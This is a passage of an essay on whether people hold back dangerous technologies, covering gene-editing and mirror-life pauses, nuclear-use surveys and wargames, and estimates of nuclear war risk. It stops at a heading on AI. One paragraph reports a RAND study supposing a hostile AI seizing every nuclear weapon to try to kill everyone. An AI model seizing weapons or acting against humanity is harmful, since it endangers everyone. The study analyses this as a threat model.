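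AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from the three cases that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that a few respected scientists can have a large influence early on. Preventing people from using a technology also keeps it immature, since builders don't get the practice that would make it cheaper and safer. The biggest doubt the paper raises is whether the people who held back were tempted. The benefits of cleaner air are spread over millions of people, so no power company could have collected most of them. Pfizer could have made billions of dollars from an earlier vaccine, but it didn't make the decision against challenge trials. The people who did had little to gain from allowing them, which is a sensible way to organise safety decisions but isn't evidence that tempted people restrain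 themselves.

### Research that scientists paused

Biologists have a better record of stopping their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. A colleague pointed out that the bacteria might escape, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1974 splicing genes from different species had become easy, and in July Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the experiments that most worried the group until scientists could meet to discuss the risks.

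About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The conference ended a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, though many accounts describe it as the start of one. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the danger, and that a few experiments should not go ahead. The American government turned this into official guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them when no harm appeared.

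As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and required patience from a small group of people who mostly depended on public funding. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference that followed deliberately left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended at about the time their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme.

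Heritable genome editing, which alters an embryo's DNA so that later generations inherit the change, has tested restraint for longer. Scientists called for a pause in 2015, after a technique called CRISPR had made such editing much easier. That December, an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the procedure was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not reported them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

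He Jiankui is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, since one optimistic scientist acted against the judgement of almost everyone else in the field. But the restraint did not collapse afterwards. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and her colleagues looked for relevant rules in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. No births have been confirmed beyond the three children from He's experiments. Commercial interest has grown, however. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million for research into whether heritable editing can be done safely.

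Scientists have acted furthest ahead of the danger with mirror life. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can yet make, would use the opposite forms. Human immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

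In a December 2024 article in *Science*, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), an international group of scientists warned against trying to create mirror life. Some of them had been working towards it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they gave up this work and believe nobody else is now pursuing mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not support work aimed at creating mirror organisms.

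The remaining disagreement is mostly about how early to stop the research. Mirror-image proteins may make useful drugs because they last longer in the body, and few people want to ban them. But some of the same research makes a complete mirror cell easier to build. The United Nations' scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, according to Science Focus. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours a code of conduct and voluntary commitments that could lead to stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want American officials to start on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take a long time.

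The decision not to make living mirror cells may be the best civilian example of people giving up a technology because it might cause a global catastrophe. It has required little sacrifice so far, because most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules rather than living cells, and no company or army is known to depend on the cells.

### What a list of cases can show

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how common decisions to hold back a technology are. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties more easily than weapons that were never built. When a government abandons a promising project because of its risks, later observers may also assume that it stopped only because the project could never have worked.

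Maas's long list of technologies held back includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological "death dust", and nuclear-powered aircraft. He acknowledges that the reasons varied, and that some projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic fights or doubts that they would work. A few examples are also weaker than they look. Historians dispute, for example, his claim that Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years, because the rulers restricted guns but never got rid of them.

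Restraint is easy to overlook, but that doesn't mean it is common, because failures of restraint can be hidden too. The Soviet biological weapons programme would look like a success for restraint if a few insiders had not left the country and revealed it. Anyone who counts abandoned projects as examples of restraint will also include many that were dropped simply because they were bad ideas.

A list of cases of restraint can't show how often people resist temptation, because it leaves out the occasions when they gave in. Twenty good cases could mean that people resisted 80 percent of 25 strong temptations, or 1 percent of 2,000. Looking for more cases of restraint would not tell us which is closer to the truth. The histories of leaded petrol and CFCs have the opposite bias, since people remember those products because they did so much harm.

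To estimate a rate of restraint, researchers would have to define a group of cases before they knew how each one ended. Nuclear weapons programmes nearly meet this condition. Maas counts about 31 to 38 that governments undertook or considered. Ten governments, including South Africa's, built a bomb, so roughly seven in ten stopped short. That rate depends on how seriously a government must have considered the bomb to be counted, and outside pressure accounts for some of the decisions to stop. It also describes individual countries, whereas humanity had nuclear weapons as soon as one country built them.

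It is also hard to predict safety from these cases, because the reliability claim requires restraint to increase with danger, and often it hasn't. According to figures AI Impacts uses, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power kills 0.03, yet Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants. These averages leave out the link between civilian reactors and nuclear weapons. Fear of that link is reasonable, but it can't explain much of the difference between German and French nuclear policy. American motorists burned leaded petrol throughout the decades when regulators were making reactors too expensive to build.

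Whether people restrain a civilian technology seems to depend less on how many deaths it causes than on whether it has had a famous accident and whether opponents can block a project at one place, such as a reactor site or a review board. A technology that does its damage slowly, or that gives no warning before a disaster, might therefore meet very little resistance. Mirror life is the main exception, because scientists turned against it without any accident, though they had little to lose by doing so.

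## Surveys and wargames on nuclear use

Historians can study only the decisions that leaders faced, but experimenters can give people different versions of an invented situation and see which details change their answers. Since about 2010, political scientists have used survey experiments to test whether ordinary citizens share the nuclear taboo that Tannenwald saw in some American leaders. Another researcher has studied the records of Cold War wargames, in which officials acted out a crisis. People appear much more willing to use nuclear weapons in the surveys than in the wargames.

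### What Americans would approve

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the United States could destroy their laboratory with either conventional or nuclear weapons. About one person in five preferred the nuclear attack when both options had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional attack had a 45 percent chance.

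People who found nuclear weapons unthinkable would not have cared about the odds. Even those who opposed the nuclear attack mostly gave a practical reason, that other countries might follow the example and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. But in this scenario a failed attack might have let terrorists get a nuclear bomb, so people had an unusually good reason to want the more effective weapon.

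Polls show that Americans' support for the atomic bombings of Japan has fallen since 1945, which suggests that they have turned against the bomb. In November 1945, 53.5 percent supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7 percent wished that Truman had quickly used many more. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) reports that these figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 percent by 2015. However, Stanford News (2017) points out that none of these polls made people choose between killing Japanese civilians and losing American soldiers in an invasion.

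Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, moved that choice to the present. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a scenario in which Iran had attacked an American warship and the war that followed had killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could invade Iran, which would probably kill another 20,000, or try to end the war by bombing a large Iranian city. Depending on the version people read, the bombing was a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill two million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

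Most people preferred an attack that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion, whether the attack was nuclear or conventional. When the nuclear attack would kill two million, more people preferred the invasion. But in every group, at least 59 percent said they would support the president if he ordered the attack. At two million deaths, those supporters were accepting the deaths of 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved. Sagan considered it politically very significant that approval hardly fell as the number of deaths rose (Harvard Crimson, 2017).

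Another version of the story added a peace deal in which Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would lose his political power but remain a spiritual leader and not be prosecuted for war crimes. The deal was accepted by 41.1 percent, but 40.3 percent still wanted the nuclear attack, although it was no longer necessary to save the soldiers. Some people said they supported bombing as revenge for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Iran did not carry out.

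Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in a war like this, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. Their conclusion is fair for the war they described, but Preble gives two reasons not to extend it to every war. Iran attacked first in the scenario, and in a 2013 Gallup poll it was the country Americans liked least. Americans might be less willing to start a nuclear war themselves, or to bomb people they disliked less.

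### Other countries and other questions

To find out whether Americans are unusual, Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans about equal in between. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons that worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. If people object mainly to civilian deaths, they may object much less to smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons.

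Other surveys give a very different impression of British opinion. In YouGov's *Part Five*, a survey from about 2024, only 6 percent of Britons thought it would be acceptable for their country to use nuclear weapons first, and 83 percent thought it would be unacceptable. The question did not describe a war or what using the weapons might achieve. Pelopidas and Egeland (2023), in *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons*, reply to Dill and colleagues that different survey methods measure different layers of opinion, all of them real. On this view, most Britons dislike the idea of using nuclear weapons first, but many would accept it if given a strong enough reason.

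A government that wanted to use nuclear weapons would give reasons, so the experiments may be a better guide to a crisis than YouGov's question. But people in a real crisis would also hear from opponents, including allies, churches and anti-nuclear campaigners, whom most of the experiments leave out. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) make the related complaint that researchers had relied on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Their own experiment, run shortly before the 2016 presidential election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons.

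The basic finding has held up in larger and more varied studies. Sukin and her co-authors surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found that people do not hold categorical views about nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes online experiments, begun in 2019, that reused the Iranian war story. It concludes that humans have no general approach to nuclear weapons, because their answers depend heavily on the context, how they think and their personal quirks. It also warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using nuclear weapons in a deep crisis, though the answers of online volunteers are weak evidence of what leaders would do.

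Schwartz (2024) tested whether people judge a foreign country's nuclear attack more harshly than their own country's, as American officials had long assumed. In 1950 a policy paper, NSC 68, predicted that Americans would probably support their government in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that many more people in Western Europe would doubt the war was just. Schwartz gave Americans and Indians stories about a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a buried weapons laboratory, and randomly varied which country used the bomb. His summary for Lawfare reports that people were no less supportive when an ally or partner used it than when their own government did. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by a foreign country.

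Schwartz's results cast doubt on the idea that using nuclear weapons would badly damage a country's reputation, at least among people in friendly countries. Fear of foreign opinion can still restrain leaders who overestimate the backlash, and it clearly influenced Eisenhower and Dulles during the Korean War. If leaders came to believe Schwartz's results, they might worry less.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* raises a more basic objection to using surveys to explain why nobody has used the bomb since 1945. It calls the evidence impressive, if contested, but considers the research theoretically problematic. One difficulty is that a norm can restrain a government even if few citizens share it, as long as officials, allies or military planners do, and a survey of the public would miss this.

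### Officials in wargames

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied people much closer to the decision. The paper uses records of 26 wargames held between 1958 and 1972, in which teams of senior American officials and military officers played governments in an invented crisis, then discussed why they had acted as they did. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not their opponent had them.

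Some of the players also dealt with real crises. John McNaughton, a defence official who had played in games that Schelling designed, said during the Cuban missile crisis that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019) quotes him in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's work that also gives the number of games in which players mentioned each reason for holding back.

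| Reason | What players said or implied | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its allies might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons would not help, or conventional ones would do | 9 |
| Reputation | Other people would condemn the user | 8 |
| Ethics | Using them would be wrong | 2 or 3 (Ludvik gives both figures) |
| Precedent | Others might follow the example | 1 |

Players could give several reasons in the same game. They gave only deterrence in five games and only practicality in a sixth. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so we cannot tell from these records whether any of them would have been enough on its own. The citizens who opposed a nuclear attack in *Atomic Aversion* worried mainly about precedent, but officials hardly mentioned it.

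Ludvik accepts that the records contain little sign of a taboo, but he disputes or doubts roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' remarks. For example, after a 1972 game called EPSILON, players said they had seen no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited conflict. They added that nobody could assure them that a nuclear attack would not escalate the war or, if it did, that it would achieve anything worthwhile. Pauly classified this as deterrence, though the remarks are at least as much about whether nuclear weapons would be useful.

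Refusal to use nuclear weapons is also weaker evidence of restraint in some games than in others. One game was about a crisis in Poland, and Ludvik points out that its players may have had no more reason to use nuclear weapons than real Western governments had when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956. Officials also rarely replayed the same game from the same starting point, so the 26 games are more like separate historical cases than repeated trials of one experiment.

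The best evidence of restraint comes from a game called DETEX. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still doubted that a nuclear attack would stop the enemy from attacking again.

Players may also have had moral objections that they did not express in moral terms. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines games from the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Many of its staff had fled from or lived through the Second World War, and few of them thought about nuclear war casually. An official who hated the idea of destroying a city might well have told colleagues that the attack was impractical, since that was the kind of argument they expected. Counting explicit references to ethics would miss such objections, though this explanation is as hard to test as Tannenwald's similar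 argument about Korea.

### Why citizens and officials seem to disagree

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers told participants. Americans who read the scenario about a war with Iran learned how many soldiers and civilians would probably die under each option, and they did not have to deal with Iran's response. Officials in a wargame had to guess what would happen next while another team tried to defeat them. The EPSILON players wanted assurance that a nuclear attack would work and would not start a larger war, two worries that the Iran scenario largely removed.

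Approving a decision is also easier than making it, so citizens who would have preferred an invasion might still support a president who had ordered a nuclear attack, out of loyalty or because they assumed the president knew more. That may be why approval stayed at 59 percent in the version with two million deaths, even though more people preferred the invasion.

The participants differed as well. In the 1960s, Stanford undergraduates played games similar to the officials' and were much less cautious. This suggests that the format does not explain the whole difference, and that experience or responsibility makes people more careful. But officials also respond to public opinion. In one experiment, British members of parliament and British and American government employees were significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons when told that the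 public supported it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that they also became more likely to believe that their leaders would order one.

Nobody in the surveys or wargames could die as a result of their answer. Some citizens may have used a survey to express anger at Iran without thinking hard about what they were approving. Officials could have been equally careless in a wargame, so their caution is some evidence that they would be cautious in reality. But they were playing in front of colleagues and superiors, who might have thought less of someone who used nuclear weapons too quickly.

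### When the enemy can hit back

None of the targets in Schwartz's experiments had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran in Sagan and Valentino's. The Americans who approved of bombing an Iranian city accepted that many people would die, but those people were Iranians. Their answers are strong evidence against a widespread taboo, but we can learn little from them about whether these Americans would risk their own destruction.

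Polls about nuclear-armed enemies come closer to that question. In March 2022, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* found that only 44 percent of Americans would support using nuclear weapons if a NATO ally suffered a nuclear attack. The pollsters had just reminded them that the United States had promised to defend its allies this way. More people, 59 percent, would have supported bombing Iran, even though the enemy in the NATO question had already used nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for the difference, but the questions differed in other ways, including whether the victims were American.

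The British were more willing to retaliate for an attack on their own country. In YouGov's survey, 55 percent supported a nuclear counterattack if Britain were attacked with nuclear weapons, 22 percent opposed it and 23 percent didn't know. Many people would support a nuclear attack on an enemy that could destroy them, even though it might provoke further attacks. Some respondents may have assumed that Britain would have nothing left to lose, or that hitting back would prevent a second attack.

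American officials faced a similar choice in a more recent game, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in *The Bomb* (2020). At two meetings during President Barack Obama's second term, officials considered the same invented crisis, in which Russia had invaded a Baltic country and, when it began to lose, fired a small nuclear weapon at NATO forces. A group of deputies chose to respond with conventional forces and diplomatic pressure. Their superiors, including cabinet members, later chose to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Belarus had no nuclear weapons, but its ally Russia could still have retaliated, so these officials accepted, at least in a game, some risk of a much larger nuclear war.

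## What eight decades without nuclear war can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a run that had lasted 81 years by August 2026. A run that long could easily happen even if the danger of nuclear war were quite large, so it doesn't prove that the danger is small, though many people take it as proof.

### Which risks fit the record

Suppose that each year there is an independent probability *p* that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war. The chance of 81 years without any use is then (1 − *p*)^81.

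| Yearly chance of use | Average wait for a use | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 92% |
| 1% | 100 years | 44% |
| 3% | 33 years | 8% |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.02% |

If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent, avoiding one for eight decades would have taken astonishing luck. A yearly chance of 3 percent is also hard to believe, though not impossible, since it would have left about a one in twelve chance of avoiding war for this long.

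Choosing between annual risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent is much harder. Eight decades without nuclear use are only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so someone who found the two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now favour 0.1 percent by about two to one. Favouring it by twenty to one would require about 330 years without nuclear use, which we can't reach until the 2270s.

If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack stays at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one in the next 81 years is 8 percent. At 1 percent a year, it is 56 percent. Most people would call leaders reliable at either rate, because they would get through at least 99 years in every 100, on average, without using the weapons.

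The calculation also gives a quiet year such as 1993 the same risk as 1962. If Schelling was right about brinkmanship, much of the danger comes in crises. Suppose all of it fell in ten crises, each with a 10 percent chance of nuclear use. The chance of getting through all ten would be 35 percent, so we can't rule out a 10 percent risk in the next serious crisis.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a run like this into a single estimate. His rule of succession is that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

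(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 81 years without nuclear use, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance of use in the next year, or about 1.2 percent. The same reasoning gives roughly an even chance of another 81 years without it.

Laplace's rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible before the run began. It then gives less weight to risks that fit the 81 years poorly, and the weighted average is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. But nobody in 1945 should have thought a yearly risk above 50 percent was as likely as one below it. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 percent and leads to an estimate of 0.6 percent. Under Laplace's rule, counting 1945 as a year in which nuclear weapons were used raises the estimate to 2.4 percent, though one could object that the United States then had a monopoly on them.

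The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year and takes into account only whether somebody used a weapon. It would produce the same estimate for 81 calm years as for 81 years that included B-59 and Petrov's alarm. The 1.2 percent is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out other things we know about nuclear weapons.

### Would anyone survive a nuclear war?

These estimates cover any use of nuclear weapons in war, from one small weapon fired at a column of tanks to the destruction of hundreds of cities. Only the largest wars could threaten the human species, and even those probably would not end it.

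Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues asked whether a hostile AI that controlled every nuclear weapon could kill everyone. This is close to the worst case for nuclear war, because the attacker is trying to cause extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

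The RAND team was more worried about engineered pathogens and about industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. But it considered only human extinction and set aside the collapse of society. A collapse from which survivors could never recover would also be an existential catastrophe, and Vermeer's argument does little to rule one out.

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send up black soot, which sunlight would heat and lift into the stratosphere. Rain couldn't wash it out there, so it would block sunlight for years. In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled the effects on climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia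 that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere.

Critics dispute how much soot would get that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group replied that the simulated target, a suburb of Atlanta, had much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the amount of soot reaching that height depends heavily on the amount of fuel, so each group could be right about the kind of city it considered.

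The number of people who starve also depends on what the survivors do. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food. Researchers connected with ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters, have calculated that countries could prevent much of the famine if they kept trading, switched crops quickly and fed less grain to animals. This is physically possible, but it requires a great deal of cooperation just after a nuclear war.

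Even if 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would be left. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on an earlier study of the 150-million-tonne case, put the chance that it would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This was his personal judgement, not a result of the model, but it deserves some weight because he had helped to draw attention to nuclear winter and had no obvious reason to play it down.

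### Does survival hide the danger?

Some philosophers and scientists think we should distrust any reassuring history of survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate how often the worst disasters happen, because nobody survives to record them.

Their main example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50 percent chance of an eruption in a given period, and suppose intelligent life has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and 50 of those remain inhabited. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes 550 inhabited planets, of which only one in eleven has an eruption in its past. Inhabitants who took one in eleven as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

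In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the factor is

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

This grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. If they are right, humanity's survival since 1945 is no evidence about the risk of a war that nobody could survive.

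Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. People on a planet that has survived for a long time know that they survived, which is a reason to think that dangerous events are rare. They also know how often such events occurred, and among survivors this number tends to be too low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the inhabitants should believe that the true rate is close to the one they observe.

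He asks the reader to imagine a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose own life never depended on it. If the Martian saw no fatal eruptions over a long period, she would conclude that they are rare. A human with the same geological evidence should conclude the same, even though the human could not have observed a fatal eruption, because only the evidence matters.

We can imagine 1,000 planets where the yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone is 0.1 percent, and another 1,000 where it is 3 percent. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets still have people on them, but only about 85 of the riskier ones do. Someone living on one of the surviving planets is therefore probably on a safer one, even though nobody on any of them could remember a fatal war.

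Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed question about what people can infer from their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay from 2022, had already argued that estimates of catastrophic risk should not include the correction, though its author was extremely uncertain. But Thomas's side seems stronger, especially for nuclear weapons. He points out that if a researcher goes looking for 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are poor evidence that the diet is healthy, but they would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen the same people when they were young. People were already alive in 1945 and could ask how long humanity would last, so humanity in the nuclear age is more like the group chosen young.

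If Thomas is right, Shermer could reasonably treat humanity's survival as evidence, even though only survivors can look back. But it should be weighed like any other evidence, and it favours a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only two to one.

The dispute matters much less for a nuclear war that left survivors. Had the superpowers fought a nuclear war in 1962, there would almost certainly be people today who knew about it. If humanity had a 99 percent chance of surviving such a war, the factor in the volcano example would fall from 5.5 to 1.005. If we instead used one person's chance of surviving, a war that killed 5 billion of 8 billion people would give a chance of three in eight and a factor of about 1.8. That is still smaller than the difference between the usual estimates of the risk. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural disasters.

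### Estimates built from parts

Since the run of years can't settle the matter, some researchers break the path to war into steps and estimate each one. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, did this in 2008 for a war that begins with a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

- the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, which he put at three in fifty years, or 6 percent
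- the chance that one of them becomes a full crisis, for which he used one in three
- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, from 10 to 50 percent
- the chance that this grows into a full-scale war, also from 10 to 50 percent.

The result is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Hellman considered only this one route to war, and elsewhere he has judged the total risk to be nearer 1 percent a year. The method is weak because its last two numbers are guesses. No crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear use, so there are no cases from which to estimate how often one would, or what would happen next.

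In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler studied a different route to nuclear war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles in response. They used public records to estimate how often warning systems produce serious false alarms and how often the two countries are in a crisis. They combined these rates with the chance that leaders would believe an alarm and launch. Because the inputs were so uncertain, they ran the model many times with different values. Their estimates of the annual probability of such a war varied by a factor of more than 100, with the highest at several percent.

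Their approach uses the close calls that Laplace's rule ignores. But we know much more about how often alarms occurred than about how near any leader came to believing one. Tertrais and Pelopidas could use the same model and get very different answers. In 2018 Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville described 14 ways a nuclear war could start and listed 60 incidents that might have led to one, but they did not try to calculate a total probability.

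*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuition, ranging "from zero to certainty". That is a fair description of the less careful ones. Hellman at least shows which guesses his answer depends on, so a critic who thinks 10 percent is too high for one of them can put in 1 percent and see how the answer changes.

### What forecasters expect

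Another approach is to ask people who know about nuclear weapons or have a good record of predicting other things. In the largest study of this kind, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys. A sample of the American public answered a shorter version.

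| Group | Median forecast by 2045 | Middle half of the group | Median as a yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without such a war at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% | 96% |
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% | 82% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% | 67% |

The last two columns are simple conversions of the medians. They show that 81 years without such a war would be unsurprising if any of the groups were right, so the historical record isn't enough to determine which one to believe. The experts also disagree with one another more than the medians suggest. A quarter of them gave forecasts equivalent to about 1 percent a year or more, and another quarter gave 0.05 percent or less.

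The superforecasters and the experts disagreed more about mistakes than about deliberate attacks. The median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 at 1 percent, twice the superforecasters' median. For an attack launched in the false belief that one was already under way, the experts' median was 1.3 percent, 13 times the superforecasters'. For an accidental explosion, it was 1 percent, 20 times the superforecasters'.

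Both groups, however, typically expected an accidental explosion to change the risk of catastrophe little or not at all. About 60 percent of the superforecasters and 49 percent of the experts thought it would raise the risk. About 15 percent thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into taking more care. But if a deliberate attack occurred by 2030, the median expert would quadruple the forecast probability of a catastrophe.

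Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about six months, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2045. The experts know more about the subject, but Williams and colleagues recruited few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A third of all participants gave at least one answer that contradicted another answer or their written reasoning, although the researchers had to discard fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts.

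These forecasts are not independent of the 81-year run, either, because people who gave low numbers often pointed out that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Treating the run and the low forecasts as two separate reasons for confidence therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. The medians of 5 and 1 percent appear again in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract for a talk that Harvard Kennedy School hosted in October 2025, but they come from the same kind of two-part survey and should not count as new confirmation.

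Forecasts can differ much more when the question is narrower. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. The highest estimate was 0.02 percent, and the lowest was four million times smaller. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a combined forecast of 0.35 percent that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. Its forecasters thought the most likely cause was an accident or a false alarm, which is closer to the experts' view than to the superforecasters'.

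### One bomb, a large war and extinction

People who quote these numbers often mix up very different events. In a 1997 survey, 11 nuclear experts gave estimates for any use of nuclear weapons in combat. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2045 study, asked 169 forecasters separately about the death of a tenth of humanity and about extinction. Only about a dozen of them were nuclear specialists.

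| Outcome | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Any use in combat by 2047 | 29% | Not asked |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The rows come from different people at different times, so they are only roughly comparable. But within the tournament, the specialists thought extinction was about 15 times less likely than a war that killed a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters thought it was more than 50 times less likely. This fits what Vermeer and Oman concluded on physical grounds.

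It is hard to tell whether a low-probability forecast was wrong. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists estimated the probability of a nuclear attack in the next ten years. Their median estimate was 20 percent, and no attack came. The specialists may have overestimated the risk, but even if 20 percent was correct, there was an 80 percent chance of no attack.

Small yearly risks accumulate for as long as governments keep the weapons, as Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, concludes that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done, although each government may leave the problem to the next. This is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, but if the risk fell quickly enough, catastrophe would not be inevitable. For example, a risk that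 began at 1 percent a year and halved every twenty years would add up to about a 25 percent chance of nuclear use over the entire future.

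## Whether the record carries over to AI

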